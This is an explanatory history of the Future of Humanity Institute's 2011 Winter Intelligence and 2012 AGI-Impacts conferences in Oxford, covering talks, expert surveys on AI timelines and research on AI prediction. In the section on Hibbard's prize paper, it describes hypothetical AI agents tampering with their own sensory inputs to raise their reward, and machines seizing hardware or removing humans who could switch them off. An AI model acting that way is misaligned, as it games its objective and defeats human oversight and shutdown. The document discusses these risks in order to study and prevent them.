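# The Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence and AGI-Impacts conferences, Oxford, 2011 and 2012

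## What was the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference, and what did its participants expect of AI?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford, held two conferences on the future of machine intelligence, Winter Intelligence in January 2011 and AGI-Impacts in December 2012. Winter Intelligence brought philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists together for a long weekend of talks about all kinds of intelligence, human and artificial. AGI-Impacts focused on the effects and risks of advanced AI. FHI ran it jointly with AGI-12, the fifth annual conference for researchers who want to build machines with general intelligence.

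The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed FHI from its opening in June 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Its early work leaned towards the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve people's abilities. According to the online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI turned towards existential risk, and AI in particular, between 2011 and 2015. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) Winter Intelligence came at the start of that turn, which may be why its programme was so mixed.

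Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke at the 2011 conference. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that worked on how to make very capable AI safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with general ability at or above the human level. Almost all AI research in 2011 was instead on systems built for one kind of task. Exceptions included a circle of researchers, many of them associates of Ben Goertzel, who ran the annual AGI conferences. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, calls them the AGI community and says they hold that the original dream of human-level AI was a good one and that existing methods are in principle enough to reach it in the foreseeable future. Their publicity for the *AGI-11 conference Mountain View 3-7 August 2011* billed the series as the only major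 one devoted wholly to that aim.

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in nearly all respects. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed simulation of a scanned brain on a computer. Many people at these meetings took it seriously as a way to get human-level AI without first understanding how thought works.

### The meeting of January 2011

The conference ran from 14 to 17 January at two Oxford colleges, St Catherine's and Jesus. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* page lists broad questions about what holds our experiences together, what forms intelligence can take, and how people might create effective collective or artificial intelligence. None of the questions is about danger. Ian Goldin, then director of the Oxford Martin School, to which FHI belonged, seems to have meant this event when he listed "an interdisciplinary conference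 on new kinds of intelligence" among the term's achievements in the school's *Newsletter* (2011).

FHI's short report on the conference summarizes several talks in about a sentence each. Bryce Huebner, a philosopher, argued that pooling a group's members is not enough to make the group intelligent; it also needs the right internal architecture. The economist Garett Jones discussed why high cognitive ability seems to benefit a person's society more than the person. He tentatively suggested that intelligent people find it easier to cooperate.

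Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who works on learning machines, spoke on 15 January about "universal AI" and a theory of fun. The theory is less whimsical than it sounds. As Schmidhuber sets it out in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, a curious agent has two parts. One part learns to predict, and so to compress, everything the agent has observed. The other part chooses actions, and its reward is the progress of the first. Let B(D, O(t)) stand for the simplicity of some data D to an observer O at time t, which Schmidhuber defines as minus the number of bits the observer needs to encode D. The fun in the data is then the change in that quantity:

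I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

In Schmidhuber's account, an observer who needed 1,000 bits to encode a piece of music yesterday and needs 900 today has had 100 bits' worth of fun from it. Random noise and a tune the observer knows by heart are both boring, because their encodings can't get any shorter. The observer therefore looks for patterns it does not yet know but can learn. Schmidhuber explains curiosity, art, jokes and science this way.

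A separate session covered the future of machine intelligence. Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of the art in machine perception and learning, and participants discussed how far having a body helps or limits an artificial mind. Moshe Looks of Google thought that very large data sets from the internet, smart objects and people's recordings of their own lives might produce a statistical sort of "intelligence" quite unlike the traditional picture of AI. In hindsight, this was probably the weekend's best guess about method, since the language models of the 2020s learn from such data.

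Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the foresight that people would need to steer towards safe and beneficial AI. Bostrom's title was "Superintelligence: The Control Problem". The control problem is how people who build a system much cleverer than themselves can keep it doing what they want. Bostrom's book on superintelligence came out three years later. AI risk was one of several topics that weekend, along with group minds and the economics of IQ.

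Recordings of some of the talks later went online. A post on the forum LessWrong, *January 2011 Oxford intelligence conference videos online*, singles out Bostrom's talk and Schmidhuber's "Universal AI & Formal Theory of Fun". It is unclear how many of the recordings are still available. Schmidhuber dates the video of his talk to September 2011 and points to copies on Vimeo and YouTube. FHI had also kept a YouTube channel since 2009, so those two sites are the places to look. No volume of proceedings seems to have followed. The only publication known to have come out of the conference is *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), a twelve-page technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom on a poll of the participants.

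### The poll of 16 January

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, and Bostrom collected 35 anonymous paper forms, a response rate they estimated at about 41%, which implies roughly 85 potential respondents. The form defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This definition is demanding, which matters when comparing the answers with later polls. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

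| Chance of HLMI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer (apart from "never") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two respondents thought HLMI impossible, and three more put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The report does not make clear whether the medians include these five, which could affect the 90% row. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a widely available summary, mistakenly gives 2015 as the first quartile for the 10% date. The first quartile is 2020, and 2015 is the earliest single answer.

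Respondents' estimates of when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing varied widely, with the middle half spanning forty years. No respondent thought HLMI more likely than not before 2030.

Respondents mostly named industry, academia, and the military or government as likely to develop human-level AI first, with no statistically significant difference among them. They generally gave lower odds to small independent groups and open-source projects. A few wrote in other candidates, including the finance industry and an accident in a narrow AI project.

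The form also asked for probabilities of five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. The answers clustered at both ends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the pattern did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists. This combination of great hope and great fear later became quite typical of people who work on AI risk.

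Thirty-two people answered a question about how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble a human brain. Eight chose whole brain emulation, twelve chose a design that borrows substantially from biology, and twelve chose a completely artificial design. This result does not differ significantly from an even split.

Respondents also estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat the best human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, within weeks of the survey. The median estimate was 64.5%, and answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%. One respondent mistook a practice match for the real one and believed Watson had already won. Watson did win the real match, so the group had favored the correct outcome, though without much confidence. A single event can hardly show whether its members were good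 forecasters.

A free-text question in the survey asked participants whether any milestone would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Many named an animal or a child, such as a mouse, a rat, a dog, a monkey, a toddler or a child of seven or eight. Others wanted an AI to win an Oxford Union-style debate or write the world's best chess program. One person said the milestone had already passed, since otherwise nobody would have funded such a discussion. Two of the answers, AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones and an AI that is a human-level AI researcher, have become much more interesting since.

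### How much the sample can bear

Sandberg and Bostrom described the survey as an informal poll of a self-selected group, noted that some respondents had come in parties whose members probably shared opinions, and advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". Sandberg repeated the warning in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (posted as Anders3, 2011), writing that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". Only eight of the 35 respondents gave AI or robotics as their field, while eight gave computer science and engineering and six gave philosophy. Formal background made no significant difference to most answers, including those on outcomes and on Watson.

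AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, expects a bias towards early dates, because a conference on AI attracts people who already think it will matter soon. That seems right. AI Impacts also suggests that the 41% response rate limits the bias from non-response, but this is harder to accept because more than half of the participants did not respond.

An older poll gives some idea of how large the selection effect could be. At Dartmouth College's 2006 event marking fifty years since the workshop that launched AI as a field, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 answered "never" and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. The organisers had not published these figures, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) report them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. "Every aspect" is a harder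 test than "virtually all cognitive tasks", but the wording can hardly explain the whole gap between the two in five who said "never" at Dartmouth and the two in 35 who did at Oxford.

### The polls before and after

The most comparable earlier survey is one that Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel conducted with 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's), pass third grade, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Nobel-quality research is the closest match to HLMI, and the AGI group was more optimistic about it than the Oxford group was about HLMI at every level of probability. The AGI group also clearly favoured designs that combine several approaches, while the Oxford group had no clear favourite.

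Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013, and one of the four groups they surveyed was the participants of the second Oxford meeting, AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts. Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the meeting, sent it out about ten days later, and got answers from 72 of 111 people (65%), the highest response rate of the four groups. The other groups were the audience of a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI (43 of 88 responded), a Greek association of AI researchers (26 of about 250) and the hundred most-cited AI authors (29 of 100).

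| Group and year | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 (Nobel-quality research) | 21 | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence, January 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts, December 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups of 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

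The 2150 and 2065 dates in the last column come from different groups answering different questions, so the drop doesn't show that people changed their minds between the two Oxford conferences. Most of the 2012 respondents did technical work and believed in AGI as a research goal. Müller and Bostrom asked them about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a lower bar than virtually all cognitive tasks. They also left "never" answers out of their averages, and 28 of the 170 respondents had ticked "never" for the 90% date.

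In the 2012 group, 46% thought whole brain emulation might contribute most to HLMI, compared with none of the most-cited authors. The group gave a median 90% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. Like the 2011 participants, the group put weight on both extremes, with an average of 28% on an extremely good outcome and 24% on an existential catastrophe, compared with the most-cited authors' 8% on catastrophe.

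Some people refused to answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email. Three then responded, too few to show whether the results were skewed.

### The answers of 2011 in late 2026

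Experts surveyed in 2026 gave dates for AGI close to those given in 2011. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and it asked them about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, the same year the Winter Intelligence participants chose, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

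The match is partly a coincidence of wording. The 2050 date from 2026 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date for a 50% chance of AGI to the later 2050s. The panel's definition is also strict, requiring a system that is on sale, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human.

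The wording of a question can change these answers a great deal. The largest survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, was conducted in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, gives the respondents' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI as 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later. By comparison, a difference of a few years between the 2011 and 2026 estimates means little.

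The 2026 panel seems to be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. He found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, though their forecasts were closer than those of the general public or of forecasters with strong records in geopolitics.

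The milestones from 2011 point to earlier dates than the medians do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the same panel's median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts were at about 81% and another quarter at about 30%. One year later, in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Whether this makes AI "as good as the best human mathematicians" depends on how much one credits the human who guided the early stages, but the milestone looks passed, or very nearly, for proving hard theorems. If it has been passed, HLMI should arrive by about 2031, according to the estimate of the respondent who proposed the milestone.

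It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the level of a human AI researcher. AI already speeds up research, including research on AI itself, but it can do so considerably without being able to replace the researchers, so the speed-up alone does not meet the 2011 respondent's condition. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think the feedback loop from AI speeding up AI research could produce superintelligence as soon as 2027. If that happens, HLMI will have come before 2030, the earliest date given for a 50% chance of HLMI on any of the 35 forms.

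## How was the 2012 AGI-Impacts conference run, who spoke, and what followed it?

FHI hosted two conferences at St Anne's College for the second Oxford meeting, which it called the Winter Intelligence Multi-Conference 2012. AGI-12, the AGI community's conference, ran from 8 to 11 December 2012, with Ben Goertzel as chair. AGI-Impacts ran on 10 and 11 December.

AGI-Impacts overlapped with AGI-12, although the Future of Humanity Institute's call for papers, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, listed it as immediately following AGI-12. According to the programme in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, AGI-12 used the Monday and Tuesday mornings for tutorials, a neuroscience session and a discussion of a shared research roadmap, and AGI-Impacts used the afternoons. Anyone registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts for free.

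Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, ran the academic side, with help from the research fellows Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, handled the practical side with Alexandre Erler, Daniel Dewey and others. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller thanks two sponsors, a European research network on cognitive systems and robotics and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists different sponsors, AISB, a society for AI research, and "AGI", which may have endorsed the conference without funding it.

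None of FHI's questions in 2011 concerned danger. In the 2012 call for submissions, FHI asked how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines, which directions of research to avoid, how to stay rigorous in a field where experiments are impossible, and whether research on controlling AGI could lead to practical security protocols. Müller received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. Applicants were asked only for abstracts of 400 to 800 words, so the reviewers probably judged those rather than full papers.

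### Builders in the audience

Müller reports that about 150 people attended AGI-12 and that the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts. He and Bostrom sent a poll to 111 people after the conference, so his figure may be too high. He also says the AGI community proposed linking the two conferences.

This mattered because a safety proposal has no effect until AI builders adopt it, and in 2012 few of the people worried about AGI were building AI. At Oxford they could present their arguments to people with working prototypes, who could object that a proposal made no sense for a real system. Some of the builders gave papers on safety themselves. Goertzel presented a design meant to keep an AI's original goals intact while it improves itself, and Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who had papers at AGI-12, contributed to AGI-Impacts as well.

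Participants put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24% on average, which suggests that they took the risk seriously. They filled in the poll after the meeting, so the talks may have influenced their answers, though it is hard to say how much.

Most of the people who would later build the strongest systems were also not in the audience. Bill Hibbard, who won the meeting's safety prize, told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, "I'm not trying to create AI." He expected IBM, Google, the US defence research agency DARPA or some other body with large resources to do it. The smaller 2011 meeting may have had the more consequential guest list in that respect, because Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, which he had just co-founded and which Google later bought.

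### The speakers

Publicity for the two events listed their keynote speakers together, which makes it easy to credit a talk to the wrong conference. For example, Goertzel named six speakers in a single list in a reminder to the AGI mailing list. They were divided between the two conferences as follows.

| Keynote speaker | Field | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Boden | Cognitive science | AGI-12 | Creativity and AGI |
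| David Hanson | Humanoid robots | AGI-12 | Growing a friendly AGI through "lovable characters" |
| Angelo Cangelosi | Robotics | AGI-12 | How robots might get from sensing and moving to symbols |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | AGI-12 | The superintelligence control problem |
| Bruce Schneier | Computer security | AGI-Impacts | Trust and security |
| Steve Omohundro | Machine learning | AGI-Impacts | Autonomous technology and the greater human good |

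Müller's account leaves out Hanson, so he may not have spoken. The table lists Bostrom's talk on control, which had nearly the same title as in 2011, on the first day of the builders' own conference, two days before the meeting on risk began.

Eight of the eleven accepted papers later appeared in the 2014 journal issue, along with Omohundro's keynote. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson probably wrote two of the other three, since *Volunteers for AGI12?* (Sandberg, 2012) named both among the people presenting papers.

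Schneier's keynote never became a paper. Müller records that it set out the theory in *Liars and Outliers* (Schneier, 2012), a book on how societies keep people trustworthy enough for strangers to deal with one another. *Bruce Schneier*, an online discussion of the book (Newcomb, Lebkowsky and Schneier, 2012), reprints his summary. He argues there that every cooperative system contains parasites and must stop them from destroying it. He frames this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. "Cooperators" act in the group's interest, and "defectors" act in their own. Societies limit defection through morals, reputation, laws and security systems.

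New technology upsets this arrangement because it lets one defector do more damage. A fishery can survive a few people who overfish, until they get driftnets and can wipe out the stock alone. Schneier writes in *How to Trust Your Neighbors in a Networked World*, an extract in Gizmodo, that defectors also adopt new tools faster than society can build new pressures against them. Yet he does not want to eliminate defection, because a defector is just someone who breaks the rules, and sometimes the rules are wrong, as they were for the people who helped slaves escape in the American South.

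FHI had clear reasons to want this talk. A very capable AI would greatly increase the damage one person could do. It might also become a defector itself, and morals and reputation might have little influence on it, which would leave only laws and security systems to restrain it.

In December 2023, Schneier posted a talk on AI and trust to his blog (*Entries Tagged "Liars and Outliers"*). He now thought he had missed how different the four pressures are. Morals and reputation support trust between people who know each other, while laws and security technology support the impersonal trust that lets us board a plane. He expected people to mistake AI services for friends and companies to exploit the mistake, so he wanted governments to regulate the organisations behind AI. He called it "a weird fear" that an AI might harm people in pursuit of a simple goal, which was the subject of the other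 keynote at AGI-Impacts.

### The Turing Prize and Hibbard's paper

The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on how to give AGI a safe architecture or safe goals. It called the award the 2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper, after Alan Turing, who was born in 1912. The prize is separate from the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Papers at either conference could win. Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center, won with a paper from AGI-12.

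Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, starts from a standard mathematical picture of an agent. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o. The record of everything so far is the history h. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The value of a history is then

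v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the highest v(ha) that any action a offers)

where v(ha), the value of taking action a after history h, averages over what the agent might observe next:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

The agent needs a model of its environment to get those probabilities. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined an ideal agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations, but no computer can do this calculation. Hibbard's agent uses only one program, which may include random choices. It picks the program q with the highest score P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observed history and |q| is the program's length in bits. Programs score higher if they fit the history well and lower if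 they are long.

Hibbard proves that the agent can find this program in finite time. Some program lists the observations in order, so it produces the history with certainty. If that program is n bits long, it scores 4^(−n). Any longer program scores less, even if it fits the history perfectly. The agent therefore only has to check the programs of n bits or fewer, which are finite in number but far too many to check in practice.

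Hibbard uses this framework to analyze several ways an agent can go wrong, including self-delusion. An agent whose utility depends only on what it observes can raise that utility by tampering with its own inputs, much as someone can raise a thermostat's reading by holding a match to its sensor. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. Tampering with the inputs then leaves the agent less certain about the world, which tends to lower its utility. This works only if the world is partly random, because an agent that had learned the rules of a fully predictable world would no longer need to observe it.

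Another danger comes from what Omohundro calls "AI drives". A machine built only to compute digits of pi might take computing hardware from humans, or remove humans who could switch it off. Hibbard prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions" because the agent in this mathematics has no drives, only a utility function, and such actions happen to raise its utility. He argues that an agent whose utility rises with human well-being would not gain utility by harming people.

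People cannot write down their own values accurately. Hibbard draws an analogy with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had worked better than rules written by linguists. AI might learn human values in a similar way, but this would take a powerful AI, and making such an AI safe requires already knowing those values.

Hibbard tries to break the circle with two agents. The first, π₆, only learns. Other AI systems, which he assumes are safe and about as capable as humans, talk with people while π₆ observes and builds a model of the world that includes every person's values. He proves that π₆ will report its best model and do nothing else. The history is already fixed when π₆ starts to compute, so no action can improve its score, and it does not predict what its report will cause.

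The second agent, πₘ, acts in the world. It shows possible futures to the modelled people, asks them to rate each from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings, with extra weight on improvements for those who are worst off. The ratings come from people as they are now, so πₘ gains nothing by changing their values to make them easier to please. The average covers only people alive at the start, so πₘ also gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied.

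Hibbard acknowledges that he has no proof that πₘ avoids every unintended behaviour, and that the modelled people only look at a future instead of living in it. He also thinks πₘ should update its utility function as people change, which carries its own risks. Even so, he concludes that πₘ would not cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction near zero. That conclusion holds only if the learned model is accurate about futures unlike anything in its data, and this accuracy is much of what has to be proved. The safe surrogates are also a large assumption, because anyone who could build safe human-level AI would already have solved a good part of the problem.

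Seven years later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep AI under human control. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) matches each of these principles to his own paper, which he says had been "largely forgotten", and takes the agreement as a form of vindication.

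The resemblance holds for the first and third principles, and both authors suggest showing people possible futures and asking what they think of them. The match on uncertainty is looser. In Russell's scheme, a machine still unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, and to let them switch it off. Hibbard deals with the initial ignorance by keeping πₘ from acting until π₆ has learned, and he gives doubt no comparable role afterwards. He also concedes that his paper should have cited inverse reinforcement learning, research on inferring what someone wants from what they do. Russell had helped to found that field more than a decade before AGI-12, and Quanta Magazine (2020) associates the general approach most closely with him. Hibbard does not claim that Russell took anything from the paper, and there is no sign that he did.

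### The recordings

In 2013, FHI released videos of five talks, listed in *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. The talks were Omohundro's keynote, Armstrong's on attempts to predict AI, Sandberg's on the ethics of brain emulation, Miles Brundage's on the limits of machine ethics, and Shulman's "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones".

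The opening credits wrongly gave the year as 2013. FHI promised to replace them, but copies with the old credits may still be around. Schneier's and Bostrom's keynotes were not in this first batch.

Adam Ford, who films interviews with futurists, made the recordings and also interviewed Boden, Schneier and the philosopher Aaron Sloman. He filmed Robin Hanson outdoors by Christ Church on an afternoon that Overcoming Bias' *Adam Ford Interview* describes as freezing and grey. The Schneier interview is mostly about privacy. In a reader's partial transcript under Schneier (2013), *Video Interview with Me*, Schneier calls for government to step in where every email provider mines its users' data. He later proposed much the same remedy for AI.

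Ford's YouTube channel, which carried the same talks, is probably the best place to look for them now. The FHI website shrank to a single page when FHI closed, and the institute's final report cites the conference site only through a web archive. *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2012) links to his slides and to a video that lacks the introduction.

### After Oxford

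FHI told people who asked about the videos that it was too busy with new projects to hold a conference in winter 2013, but expected to hold one every two years. No third Winter Intelligence conference seems to have taken place. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describes only the two, but mentions a related event, the Philosophy and Theory of AI conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013, with Russell as keynote speaker.

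The next Winter Intelligence meeting would have fallen around the turn of 2015. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a newer organisation concerned with risks from technology, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. It held a second such meeting at Asilomar, California, in 2017. FHI took part in both, and Sandberg calls them influential. They shared the aim of AGI-Impacts and some of its people, and were larger, but the evidence doesn't show that they grew out of it.

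Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a better documented history, in which the conferences play a small part. It grew out of a chapter he began in 2009, and a study group at FHI discussed the drafts. Participants in the 2011 conference received an early manuscript, so influence ran at least as much from the book to the meetings as the other way. FHI's income rose substantially after the book came out. The largest grant, £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, came in 2018.

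Several people from the 2012 meeting went on to prominent work in AI safety and policy:

- Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.
- Brundage was the first-named author of a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which came out of an FHI workshop.
- Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom modelled how a race between AI projects can reward haste over caution.

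The conference probably did not launch these careers. FHI had hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, and the Cambridge centre also dates from 2012. Laurent Orseau is a more suggestive case. He co-wrote two papers in the AGI-12 proceedings, according to dblp's *AGI 2012*, and in 2016 he and Armstrong published a paper on AI agents that people can safely interrupt. They may well have met at St Anne's, but nothing on record links the paper to that week.

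FHI grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic. From 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising funds or hiring. Its AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent centre. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who admits that his history is not unbiased, blames "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy and recalls that getting one small grant paid into FHI's account took 308 emails. A large part of the 2018 grant was still unspent, so lack of money does not explain the closure.

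## How reliable did Armstrong and Sotala find AI predictions, and does the result stand?

Armstrong's talk in Oxford came out of a project with Singularity Institute researcher Kaj Sotala on how well people predict AI. The project produced two papers and several talks, which are easy to mix up. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers only timeline predictions and was published in Pilsen in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference.

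Armstrong (2012) presented the same results in *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, and apologised for Sotala's absence. He seems to have spoken at Beyond AI too. Jan Romportl, who edited its proceedings, thanked him for a "great talk" in an online discussion of the paper, also headed *How We're Predicting AI*. The list of Oxford recordings in *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* names Armstrong as the only speaker, and there is no sign that Sotala spoke there.

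Armstrong and Sotala wrote the paper in the 2014 journal issue, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It summarises the timeline results and adds five case studies. The three submitted it in March 2013, and the journal put it online in April 2014.

### How they judged a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala count any statement that narrows what we should expect of the future as a prediction. They sort predictions about AI into four types:

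- Timelines and outcomes say when something will happen. Alan Turing, for example, expected a machine to have a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000.
- Scenarios say what will follow if some condition holds. Robin Hanson argued that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run.
- Plans say that a course of action will work, such as building an AI through whole brain emulation.
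- Issues and metastatements cover obstacles to AI and claims about the whole field, including claims that AI is impossible.

People make these predictions in several ways. Some use a causal model to work out a result from the forces that produce it, as physicists do. Others use a non-causal model, which extends a trend without explaining it. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who takes the "outside view" groups AI with other cases and expects it to follow the same pattern. Other predictions rest on philosophical argument, or on the judgement of an expert or non-expert.

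Most timeline predictions depend at some point on expert judgement. Even a forecaster who uses Moore's law has to judge how much computing power AI needs. The psychologist James Shanteau found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon find out whether they were right. Armstrong described this feedback in his Summit talk as "towering above all else".

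People who predict the arrival of AI get almost no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala thought timeline predictions clearly met only one of Shanteau's ten conditions, that people expect some errors, so they had reason to expect poor predictions before looking at any data. They thought a forecaster could do better by splitting the problem up or building an explicit model. Their best example was whole brain emulation, where the steps are fairly clear, but Sandberg's simulations still spread its arrival date across the entire century.

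A non-causal model is hard to check because it contains no reasons for its predictions. Armstrong and Sotala suggested imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in ways the model doesn't include, and asking whether the model would still hold. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on a model of Hanson's, in which the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry form a series of revolutions. The timing of these revolutions is supposed to indicate when the next one will come, and Hanson expects it to involve AI.

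If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, industry would plausibly have started later. Hanson's model would then give a different date for the next revolution, even if AI were just as hard to build. The ancient Greeks might also have begun a slower industrial revolution much earlier. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has to say either that such accidents could not have happened or that they would not have mattered.

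Moore's law does better on this test. It is hard to think of a small change to history that would have broken it, as long as technological civilisation survived, though the law may need a market economy. People disagree about which alternative histories are plausible, so the test can't refute a model on its own. It is more useful for finding out what they disagree about.

### What the database showed

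Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each one to a single date for human-level AI, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. He admitted the process was somewhat subjective and put the data online so that others could make their own estimates.

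Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years, and there was no sign that opinion was converging. Even without the predictions for after 2100, the standard deviation of the dates was 26 years.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about why the predictions were so poor. One is that predictors always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the work seem worthwhile but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong soon. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence for the theory.

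The other theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They rejected the theory because only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This seems right, but neither test has a baseline for how many predictions would fall in a ten-year band by chance, so it is hard to tell how meaningful the difference between 34% and 22% is.

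They also found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and the predicted times to AI were distributed in much the same way as in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a warning that newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so all 15 had failed, and there were no successful predictions to compare them with. The similarity suggests that people had kept choosing the same delays, though it does not show that the later predictions would fail too.

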